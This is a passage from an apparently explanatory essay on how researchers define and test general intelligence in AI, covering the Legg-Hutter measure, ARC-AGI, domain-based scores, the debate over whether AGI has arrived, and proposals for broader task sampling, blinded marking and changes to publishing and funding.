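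Even AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score arbitrarily close to zero on a different one. Leike and Hutter also proved that on some machines an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can, because the most heavily weighted environment permanently stops rewarding any agent that acts. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

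Nobody would choose such a machine on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural. However, it is hard to define a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another proposal would allow only machines whose programs have short translations into those of an agreed standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

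*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) fairly calls Legg and Hutter's definition "non-anthropocentric", since it doesn't mention people. But the definition still needs an observer, because its verdict on a machine depends on whoever chooses the computer, much as Turing's depended partly on an average interrogator. No machine can calculate the score exactly, so anyone who wants a practical test has more choices to make.

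### Twenty people against a simple program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, built a simplified test of this kind and gave it to 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department. Each person played seven games on networks of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the network in a repeating pattern, leaving rewards and penalties. The player had to work out which character was which and where to go. The experimenters marked the characters with neutral symbols to avoid hints, such as a skull and crossbones for Evil.

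Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings in each situation, also played the same games. A player moving at random would average 0. The people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259, which was not a significant difference.

The experimenters had helped the program by trying 400 combinations of settings, with 1,000 practice sessions each, and keeping the best. But they didn't think this explained the result. They didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they thought the test wasn't general enough.

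The experimenters were probably right, since the program could do nothing else that we associate with intelligence. But this means they trusted the universal test only as far as it agreed with what they already believed about people and programs, much as early psychologists kept Binet's scale because it agreed with teachers. Human tests were no better for the purpose, since simple programs could already do well on IQ tests. Two of the experimenters, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), argued against using IQ tests on machines in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*.

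### Learning as efficiently as a person

Chollet observed in 2019 that a system can become skilled at almost anything with enough practice or help from its programmers. He therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old. By this definition, if two students reach the same standard in chess from the same starting point, the one who needed fewer games is more intelligent.

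A fair comparison between people and machines requires a common starting point. Chollet chose what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things have goals, along with small numbers and simple geometry. His ARC puzzles rely on this knowledge and avoid language. An animal that navigates by echoes, such as a bat, would presumably need a different starting point. Chollet says he wanted to measure human-like intelligence, and he grants that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". A researcher interviewed by Nautilus objects that ARC amounts to asking a system to behave like a human.

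The ARC Prize foundation now runs the tests. The original puzzles were hard for AI for years, but newer models solve most of them. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24% in that year's competition. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of these games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

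OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the lower score comes from the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The other seems fairer for comparing the model with people, since the human players could remember their reasoning between moves.

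In the second set-up, the model also used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. Its human standard was the median number of actions among players who finished a level, which probably overstates how efficient people are because it excludes those who got stuck.

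ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Whether the model is that efficient depends on which resource is measured, because it needs fewer moves than people do but much more energy. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while running the model on the test cost about $19,000. The scores also don't account for how much data the model was trained on, although Chollet's definition includes experience.

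In April 2026, Semafor presented ARC-AGI-3 as a test that would provide a warning when general AI arrives. ARC Prize doesn't think general AI has arrived. The foundation had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove it had, although its view may now look like another case of the AI effect. As ARC Prize points out, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

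The whole series is based on Chollet's idea that general AI will have arrived when nobody can think of a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Unlike a fixed benchmark, this gives researchers a reason to keep looking for such tasks. But if they find none, they may only have looked in the wrong places. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that such a task exists, and a year's search would find it half the time. After a year without success, the chance that one exists is still two in three (0.4 ÷ 0.6). The definition also counts only tasks where people do better than AI, so a machine that beat people at nearly everything would still not qualify if it couldn't do one thing that any child can.

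### Ten parts of a human mind

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took their 2025 definition more directly from psychology. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces it to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human ability into broad domains by how people's test scores correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains, including reading and writing, mathematics and several kinds of memory, and weighted them equally. A system that matches a well-educated adult in all of them scores 100%. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at a little under 60%, and gave both almost no credit for storing new long-term memories.

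Weighting every domain equally is also a choice, even if it looks neutral. With ten equally weighted domains, a system that was perfect in nine but could never remember anything new would score 90%. An employer might consider it much less than 90% as useful as a human colleague.

The theory behind the domains can also miss abilities that all healthy adults have to the same degree, as well as those that no human has. Psychologists found the domains by studying how people differ, and healthy adults don't differ in either kind of ability.

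Google DeepMind's 2026 framework also divides general intelligence into ten faculties, but they are different ones. It lists social understanding and monitoring one's own thinking as separate faculties, but not mathematics. A model that proves theorems but can't tell when it is guessing would therefore look better on Hendrycks and colleagues' list than on DeepMind's, though both groups drew on research into the human mind.

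A 2023 DeepMind framework ranked AI systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports that the framework placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the framework classed them as "Competent" narrow AI and gave them no general AI level. The first report is right about the overall rating, although the framework also rated the models competent at some tasks.

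### What people will pay for

OpenAI's charter defines general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had similarly written that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people get paid for. Both definitions weight each task by how much people will pay to have it done, so they leave out skills that nobody pays for.

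However, AI can change prices. Suppose all paid work consists of translation worth $80 and plumbing worth $20, and an AI system learns to do all the translation. It can now do 80% of economically valuable work. If competition from the system then cuts the price of translation by 90%, the same translation is worth $8, while the plumbing is still worth $20. The system's share falls to 29%, although its abilities have not changed.

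The choice of definition can also be worth a lot of money. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an October 2025 agreement let Microsoft keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached general AI, a declaration that a panel of experts would have to verify. Whoever chose the panel would have had considerable influence over the answer.

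### Are people general?

Nearly all of these definitions use people as the standard of generality. In December 2025, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. People think they are general, he said, but "it's simply an illusion". For example, he said people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker has also called general intelligence a meaningless concept.

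The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* also reports a reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he thought that the brain and today's AI models were approximately Turing machines, which are idealised general-purpose computers, and could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

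Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors argued in reply that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people think their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

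People do fail at nearly all possible problems, but so would any learner that anyone could ever build, so this failure doesn't distinguish people from other learners. For example, a panel of ten switches can be set in 1,024 ways. If a rule gives a yes or a no for each setting, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 10³⁰⁸, and almost none of them has any pattern. Averaged over all the rules, a person or a supercomputer that has seen the right answers for 1,023 settings has only an even chance of guessing the last one. This is a simple case of the "no free lunch" theorem, which both sides accept.

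Chess is a better example because it has patterns, and machines have found many that people missed. But people can conceive of chess, since they invented it, and they can see that machines play it better. Nobody can give an example of a problem that nobody can imagine, which makes that part of LeCun's claim hard to test. People may not realize that an ability they lack is possible until they see it in a machine or an animal. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of echolocation in bats.

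Hassabis's argument also applies too broadly. If the brain is roughly a Turing machine, then an old home computer with enough extra memory could simulate a brain and eventually learn whatever a person can, though this might take longer than the age of the universe. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes that a universal machine generally runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, and might therefore be much less intelligent.

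Nothing is general by LeCun's standard and almost every computer is general by Hassabis's, so the differences worth measuring are in how well a system learns with the time and memory it has. Goldfeder and colleagues reach a similar view and would measure how quickly a system learns. They propose replacing general AI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything important that people do and could also do useful things that people can't.

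Goldfeder and colleagues reject other definitions for being centred on people, but their own includes the word "important", so someone still has to decide what is important and which tasks to time. They also conclude that their goal favours systems that build an internal model of the world, the kind LeCun has long wanted researchers to build. A researcher with a rival approach would probably have written a different definition, though that doesn't make this one wrong.

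Others argue that the human range is the only standard anyone can use, because people are the only example of general intelligence we have. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this view to both Hendrycks's group and DeepMind's 2023 framework. It is a good practical argument, since testers can recruit people to compare with and know roughly what success looks like. But they will have no measure of a machine's abilities beyond that range, and may not notice them.

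### Has it already arrived?

In January 2026, Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that today's systems were "nowhere near" general AI (Fortune, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that general AI was already here.

The four-author comment starts from a common definition of general AI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. It points out that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and argues that we should judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that the comment describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, the second is expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and the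 third is revolutionary scientific discovery. The comment argues that current models have reached the first two levels, and that few people ever reach the third.

Much of the comment argues that general intelligence doesn't require various human traits. A general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, because no person is. It doesn't need to move, and the comment cites Stephen Hawking as its example. It doesn't need to learn quickly either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year.

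Chollet could accept that last sentence and draw the opposite conclusion. The two masters have the same skill, but if they started from the same knowledge, the one who learned faster is more intelligent by his definition. So a language model that needed vastly more text than any child hears is much less intelligent by his definition than by one that measures only performance.

The philosopher Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general AI by what people can do and then call it "anthropocentric bias" to require a body. They could answer that controlling one's limbs isn't a cognitive task. Limiting the definition to cognitive tasks would then give movement a weight of zero, which a roboticist like Brooks would be unlikely to accept.

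Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In principle, a big enough look-up table could hold a good reply to every possible typed conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He thinks considering how something came about is not a bias. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that someone has been filling shops with convincing fakes.

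The table shows that good answers alone don't prove intelligence, but it doesn't show that language models are like it. The table could only repeat stored answers, whereas language models have proved theorems nobody had proved before.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of general AI. They say, citing Legg and Hutter, that the term originally meant flexible and reliable competence in a wide range of environments. High scores on benchmarks are weak evidence of that, because companies train their models for the tests and performance often drops when conditions change slightly.

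The warning about benchmarks is reasonable, but Legg and Hutter's work is awkward support for it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to judging intelligence by behaviour without looking at the process behind it, and Legg and Hutter's formula does that by counting only rewards. Leike and Hutter show that an agent could do well on it by memorising AIXI's first moves, which is the same problem as Maudlin's look-up table. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' remarks on mathematics are also out of date. They played down AI's proofs of open problems on the grounds that some problems stay open because few people have tried them, but AI systems have since settled major problems that many people had tried.

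A third reply, in Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026), is that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. Vannacci argues that engineers built the models and know they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, which explains their behaviour without the need for intelligence. To establish general AI, Vannacci would want behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

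No machine could meet this standard if its makers understood it well enough. Turing expected people to be tempted to deny intelligence to any mechanism they understood, even a brain, but Vannacci recommends doing so as a rule.

### One system, several verdicts

| Whose definition | What decides how much each ability counts | Verdict on leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | The choice of reference machine | Nobody can calculate it |
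| ARC Prize | Which tasks are easy for people | Level with people on ARC-AGI-3, but not yet general |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human domains, equally weighted | A little under 60% for GPT-5 in 2025 |
| OpenAI's charter | What people pay for | Probably not yet |
| Chen and colleagues | What we accept as evidence in people | Already general |
| LeCun | All possible problems | Not general, and neither are people |
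| Vannacci | Whether a known mechanism explains the behaviour | Not general while it does |

The verdict for OpenAI's charter is a guess based on Epoch AI's trials of current models on its own staff's work, which had disappointing results. Some of the disagreement in the table is about facts, such as how reliable the models are outside tests. But people who agreed on every fact about GPT-6 Astra could still disagree about most of the entries in the last column.

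To get any ranking of systems by intelligence, someone has to leave environments out or give some more weight than others. Without weights, one system would count as more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. In the example with three environments, this rule doesn't rank either A or B above the other, which seems right. But Leike and Hutter proved that it never ranks any agent above another if the environments include everything a computer could produce. For any two agents that behave differently, there is a first situation in which they choose different actions. One can construct an environment that leads to this situation and then rewards one agent's choice forever and punishes anything else, and another environment that does the reverse. Each agent therefore does better than the other somewhere, so even a highly intelligent agent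 doesn't outrank one that does nothing.

According to CHIA, a centre at the University of Cambridge, a group writing in the journal Science proposes dropping the single ranking and asking instead whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. This works well for a hospital choosing a system for its radiologists. Whoever defines the role decides how much each strength or weakness counts, and at least has a reason for that decision.

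In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) judges definitions by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether a definition of a vague everyday concept was true. He thought a good definition should stay reasonably close to ordinary usage, be exact and simple, and help people discover things. Zoologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful to them, although it matched ordinary speech less well. By this standard, a machine on which doing nothing counts as highly intelligent is a bad choice, even though the mathematics allows it.

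Joseph Chen's own definition is the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. It applies to both people and machines, but what counts as a benefit depends on what someone wants. His account of how Carnap dealt with an old dispute about probability may be more helpful. Carnap found that people used the word to mean either how strongly evidence supports a claim or how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. The dispute over general AI may be partly of this kind, with some people asking what a system can do and others asking how well it learns. The two chess masters play equally well but differ in how well they learn, and watching them play won't show which ability should be called intelligence.

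## How could researchers search for intelligence more widely?

Psychologists who study babies and animals can't ask their subjects to explain themselves, and they have spent more than a century developing methods to avoid misreading behavior. Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow these methods, as do Voudouris and colleagues. The methods mostly reduce observer bias. To reduce the streetlight effect, researchers would have to choose their tasks differently, and perhaps change how they decide what to publish and fund.

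### Judging unfamiliar minds

*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles. The table lists each principle, the mistake it is meant to prevent, and the likely drawback of following it.

| Mitchell's principle | Mistake it guards against | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for your own habit of seeing human qualities in things | Crediting a machine with understanding because it sounds human | Small, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it |
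| Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments | Taking a trick for an ability | Many rounds of experiments |
| Vary the test items | Taking familiarity for a general ability | New items, which people must attempt too |
| Ask how the system gets its answers | Missing a wrong rule behind a right answer | Slow work by experts |
| Separate competence from performance | Missing an ability because of an unrelated demand | A ready excuse for any failure |
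| Study failures and publish negative results | Keeping a theory because nobody reports the evidence against it | Little credit from reviewers |

Mitchell thinks the second principle may be the most important, and that AI researchers largely ignore it. To follow it, a tester thinks of another way the system could have produced the right answer, then finds a condition where the two explanations predict different results, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. Voudouris and colleagues describe a similar test of neural networks that name the objects in pictures, sometimes more accurately than people. Researchers altered the pictures so slightly that people couldn't see a difference, and the networks' accuracy collapsed. The networks had relied mostly on superficial features such as texture.

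A control experiment can have its own flaws, so one is seldom enough. In the dispute over whether babies prefer helpers, the critics tried a version in which the climbing shape bounced in both scenes, and the babies chose the two characters equally often. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that small changes to the scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. The dispute had lasted 17 years by the time of the large replication, and AI companies replace their models much faster than that. But each round should take less time with AI, because a tester can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a baby.

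Failures can suggest which control to try next. When a model scores 88%, Mitchell would look closely at the 12% it got wrong. One group of researchers did this with GPT-4 and found that it made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely string of words, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. A test whose answers were all ordinary sentences would not have revealed this. Mitchell complains that reviewers call such follow-up work incremental, and that people who publish it get a reputation as "AI deniers".

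Comparisons between people and machines also need matched conditions, such as the same instructions and the same number of practice examples. This can conflict with the need to adapt tests to the subject, as with the gibbons, who needed different apparatus to show what they could do. Models solve ConceptARC puzzles much better when they receive the grids as numbers, while people normally see colours. Giving both groups colours treats them alike but handicaps the models. Testing both groups with both formats would be better, because it separates the effect of the format from the difference between people and models, though it doubles the work.

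Finally, the person marking the answers shouldn't know whether a person or a machine wrote them. In medical trials, this kind of blinding matters most when the outcome is a matter of judgement, and so is the quality of an essay or a research plan. Suppose markers unconsciously add 10 points to any answer they think a person wrote. If they know who wrote each answer, people gain 10 points over machines. If they guess correctly 80% of the time, people still gain 6 points (8 − 2). The advantage disappears only when markers guess no better than chance, so testers should ask them to guess and report how often they were right. Blind marking requires human answers to the same questions, and it may fail if machines have a recognisable style.

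### Sampling from a list of tasks

Researchers can mark tests fairly and still miss abilities that nobody tests. Wang and colleagues found that computing dominates the benchmarks for AI agents. They recommend that designers turn to neglected digital fields, such as management and law, or aim for broad coverage. Opinion pollsters use a more systematic method called stratified sampling. To apply it, AI researchers would list the whole population of tasks, divide the list into groups, and draw tasks at random from each group.

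Suppose a test has 100 tasks from three fields, in the proportions Wang and colleagues found among benchmark tasks (using the higher of their two figures for management). The second column of numbers shows how many tasks each field would have if the tasks were divided in proportion to US employment in those fields. The success rates are invented.

| Field | Tasks in the programming-heavy test | Tasks in proportion to jobs | Model's success rate |
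|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 69 | 15 | 90% |
| Office and administrative support | 26 | 52 | 60% |
| Management | 5 | 33 | 30% |
| Model's overall score | 79% | 55% | – |

The model hasn't changed, but its score has fallen by 24 points. A tester who has only the programming-heavy test can make the same correction by reweighting its results (0.15 × 90 + 0.52 × 60 + 0.33 × 30 = 55). However, a third of the new score then depends on just five management tasks, and its standard error is about 8 points, compared with 5 if the tester draws a new sample in the right proportions. The uncorrected 79% is the most misleading of these figures, even though it has the smallest standard error, at less than 4 points.

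Reweighting can't help at all with a field that has no tasks, because the tester has no results to reweight.

The tester also has to choose the weights. If the three fields are weighted by total pay instead of number of jobs, management makes up half of the test and the score falls to about 51%. Both weightings show that 79% was too high, and their scores are much closer to each other than to 79%.

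In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) provide something close to a list of office and professional tasks. They began with the 18,796 task statements in O*NET, the US database of occupations. They kept those from jobs that require at least medium preparation, removed 147 outside their scope, and sorted the remaining 12,464 into 18 activities. The largest is analysis, with 1,732 statements, and the smallest is rule enforcement, with 30.

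They intended the list as a shared vocabulary for describing benchmarks, and they warn that the counts don't measure how much of each activity people do. A sample of 100 tasks drawn in proportion to the counts would include about 14 on analysis, about two on emergency response, and probably none on rule enforcement. Designers who want to cover every activity could take at least five tasks from each, at least 90 in all, and apply weights afterwards. Five tasks are enough to notice that a model fails completely at an activity, but not to measure how good it is.

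A task can also have the right subject and still test very little. Hua and colleagues therefore want each benchmark to come with a record of four things: the activity it represents, the setting in which the system works, the product the job requires, and the part of that product the scoring examines. They filled in this record for one task from each of three benchmarks. In a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the system must write a program that uploads a given file of users to a storage service. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty programs. One uploaded five invented users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled all the email addresses. Each passed all six of the benchmark's tests. A single added check comparing the uploaded rows with the original file caught all three.

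The record takes little work to produce, though it requires some judgement. One of the researchers filled it in without seeing the others' answers and fully agreed with them on 10 of the 12 entries. Writing the missing tasks would take much more work, especially for activities such as advising and coordination, where a single added check is seldom enough to tell good work from bad.

### Choosing experiments at random

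A researcher with a theory about where an ability will appear or break down can use it to choose tasks, or can sample tasks at random. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021) tested the intuition that random choice is wasteful. They simulated scientists who ran experiments, built theories to summarise the results and learned from one another. Some chose experiments to confirm their theory, some to refute it, some to settle disagreements between theories, and the rest chose at random.

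The scientists who chose at random ended up with the best theories. Those who followed a theory collected narrower data, which were easier to explain, so their theories fitted their own results well but misrepresented the world as a whole. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, Dubova says that this contradicts common intuitions about how science should work. It also illustrates the streetlight effect, because these scientists' theories guided where they looked.

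Suppose a theory is right under 70 of 100 possible conditions. A researcher who tests it under ten of those 70 will find it right every time. If the researcher instead chooses ten of the 100 at random, the chance of finding it right every time is less than 3%.

The simulation is weaker evidence about real laboratories, where someone has to decide what the possible experiments are. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) gives the example of a researcher who studies how people read charts without starting from a theory. The researcher would pick some kinds of chart at random, then a judgement for people to make and a type of data that suits those charts. But this still requires knowing which options exist and which go together. In AI, choosing at random from all possible tasks would be useless, since almost none of them have any pattern to learn. Random choice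 becomes useful only after someone has listed sensible tasks, and that person's expectations affect the list.

In *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues propose a compromise for the social sciences: researchers would map the ways in which experiments on a question could differ, sample from the whole map and use the results to compare many theories at once. The title comes from Allen Newell, who helped create the Logic Theorist and complained that psychologists tested one idea after another as though playing a guessing game. A researcher studying how AI systems reason by analogy might vary the alphabet, the length of the string and the number of examples together, instead of publishing a separate paper on each. This requires many more experiments, but they should cost less to run with AI models than with human volunteers.

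### Looking for failures

Researchers can also get beyond familiar tests by collecting things that AI systems get wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues did this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of an image have no steam rising from them.

Kelly and colleagues started with mistakes that people had shared on social media, identified the basic skills involved and wrote new questions about each. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple, relatable and shocking for an advanced model to fail. They then wrote close variants, for example by changing names or a picture's layout, and kept only those that at least one model also got wrong. They dropped any family of questions that turned out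 to be unclear, and any in which fewer than three in four people solved the original question. This left 136 families of four questions.

Kelly and colleagues gave each question six times to each of 18 models, nearly all newer than the questions. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times in all. This chance averaged 86% for the best five.

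This is a strict standard. A model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 in a family gets only a third of the credit, because the chance that four answers drawn from the six to the imperfect question are all correct is one in three (5/15). Small differences in accuracy therefore become large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency. The standard suits someone who wants to leave a system unsupervised, and the variants can expose weaknesses that a single question would miss. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were few errors on the other three questions.

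An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mostly to misjudging positions or directions and to miscounting, and a second AI judge put the figure at 72%. More reasoning didn't help much with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from high to low reasoning effort, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 points on visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and language, where three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

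These results identify real weaknesses, but searching only for failures creates its own streetlight effect. Suppose a person and a model each fail 100 of 1,000 everyday tasks, and their failures are unrelated. The model will fail about 90 tasks that the person solves. A test made only of those tasks would score the person at 100% and the model at 0%, although they are equally good overall. A test made only of the roughly 90 tasks that the person fails and the model solves would reverse the scores.

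Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their questions aren't a fair sample of everyday use. Their filters were milder than in this example, and the newer models did very well despite them. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, even after the researchers removed the ones people most often got wrong. The best models were therefore more accurate than people working without tools, on a test designed to show models failing at easy things. Nobody measured whether people were consistent. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly and made mistakes independently, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. People's mistakes may cluster on a few questions, which would raise that figure, but the models' 86% is not evidence that they are less reliable than people.

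The proportion of each kind of error also depends on which questions a test includes. In Humanity's First Exam, 58% of the questions come with pictures. If only 20% had, and other kinds of error were equally common with and without pictures, perception would have caused about 48% of the errors instead of 73%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of visual reasoning, classified 8,573 failures and attributed 53% to perception and 41% to mistakes about things the picture only implies.

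Models do at least as well as people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions that required judging whether objects were within a certain distance, compared with 71.3% for people. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, but a designer who collected only the models' mistakes might never have made it.

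Searching for failures is a good way to find something to fix, but it can't show how common failures are unless the designers also record how many questions the models answered correctly during the search. A random sample of questions would show how common failures are, and the two methods work best together.

### Changing what gets published and funded

Researchers who spend years designing a broader test need funding and somewhere to publish. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks cut off ideas before they can prove useful. They propose several standards of evaluation instead of one, protected venues for work that can't be compared on benchmarks, long-term funding, and training that encourages researchers to question the standards.

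Under the first proposal, a conference would rank papers separately by different criteria and accept the best from each ranking. Suppose one paper scores 9 for novelty and 2 for benchmark results, while another scores 7 for both. The second has the higher average, 7 to 5.5, but a conference that reserved some places for novel work would accept the first as well. Lotfi and colleagues would also choose partly by lottery among papers of similar quality, because hurried reviewers tend to rely on the same shortcut, often a benchmark score. They would treat strong disagreement among reviewers as a possible sign of an important idea, although reviewers may also disagree because only one of them noticed a mistake.

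Protected venues would accept work that challenges a basic assumption without offering a replacement, or that makes sense only as part of a larger change. To keep these venues from sheltering bad research forever, Lotfi and colleagues would limit each project's time and track its outcome. Such a limit might have been too short for one of their own examples, the LSTM, a neural network for handling sequences. It appeared in 1997, attracted little attention for years and later powered voice assistants. Lotfi and colleagues choose 2003 as a year when its value was not yet apparent, and a five-year limit would have run out by then.

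They say least about long-term funding, for which DARPA's early support of AI research is a mixed precedent. They want senior researchers to teach reviewers to judge ideas and assumptions instead of surface measures, and they want the best reviews to count as publications. ICML, a major conference, already gave awards for good reviewing in 2026.

The evidence for these proposals is indirect. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2007 model by Kevin Zollman. In the model, closely connected groups of scientists agree sooner, but loosely connected ones are more likely to reach the right answer. This resembles the gem-hunting experiment, in which groups explored more when nobody had shown them a ruby. Lotfi and colleagues admit they can't point to a good idea that benchmarks have destroyed. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will matter. The comparison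 supports some variety, but it doesn't show how much money to move from methods that are working.

### Who judges work without a score?

The most serious objection is that these proposals would bring back the problem benchmarks solved. Without shared scores, someone has to decide which unproven ideas deserve protection, and the decision may depend on fashion or on who makes it. Lotfi and colleagues themselves trace AI's early cycles of hype and disappointment partly to the lack of a shared standard. A reviewer's expectations also influence judgements of novelty and conceptual ambition more than they influence a count of correct answers. A conference that relied more on these judgements would reduce the streetlight effect but increase observer bias.

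Experts might not agree on what they were judging. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), researchers showed how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI by where they stood in a room. They ended up scattered, with almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means or whether AI systems have it. The projects a panel protected would therefore depend on which of these researchers sat on it.

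Lotfi and colleagues reply that they want several kinds of evaluation, and that protected work would still have to excel by some standard, such as rigour or clarity. This answers the objection that anything would be acceptable, but not the worry about personal authority, since people would still decide what counts as rigorous. Their lottery addresses that worry better because a famous name can't influence a random draw, although reviewers would still decide which papers were good enough to enter. Hiding authors' names would also help, at least in a field large enough that reviewers can't guess them.

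A conference could also keep its benchmark ranking but set aside perhaps a tenth of its places for work that judges choose in other ways. If the judges chose badly, most of the programme would be unaffected, and outsiders with a strong result could still prove sceptics wrong, as the makers of AlexNet did. The judges could write down what they expected each of their chosen projects to lead to, so that others could check these predictions years later. Judges in 1997 would probably not have predicted voice assistants, but a long list of failed predictions would be a reason to choose different judges.
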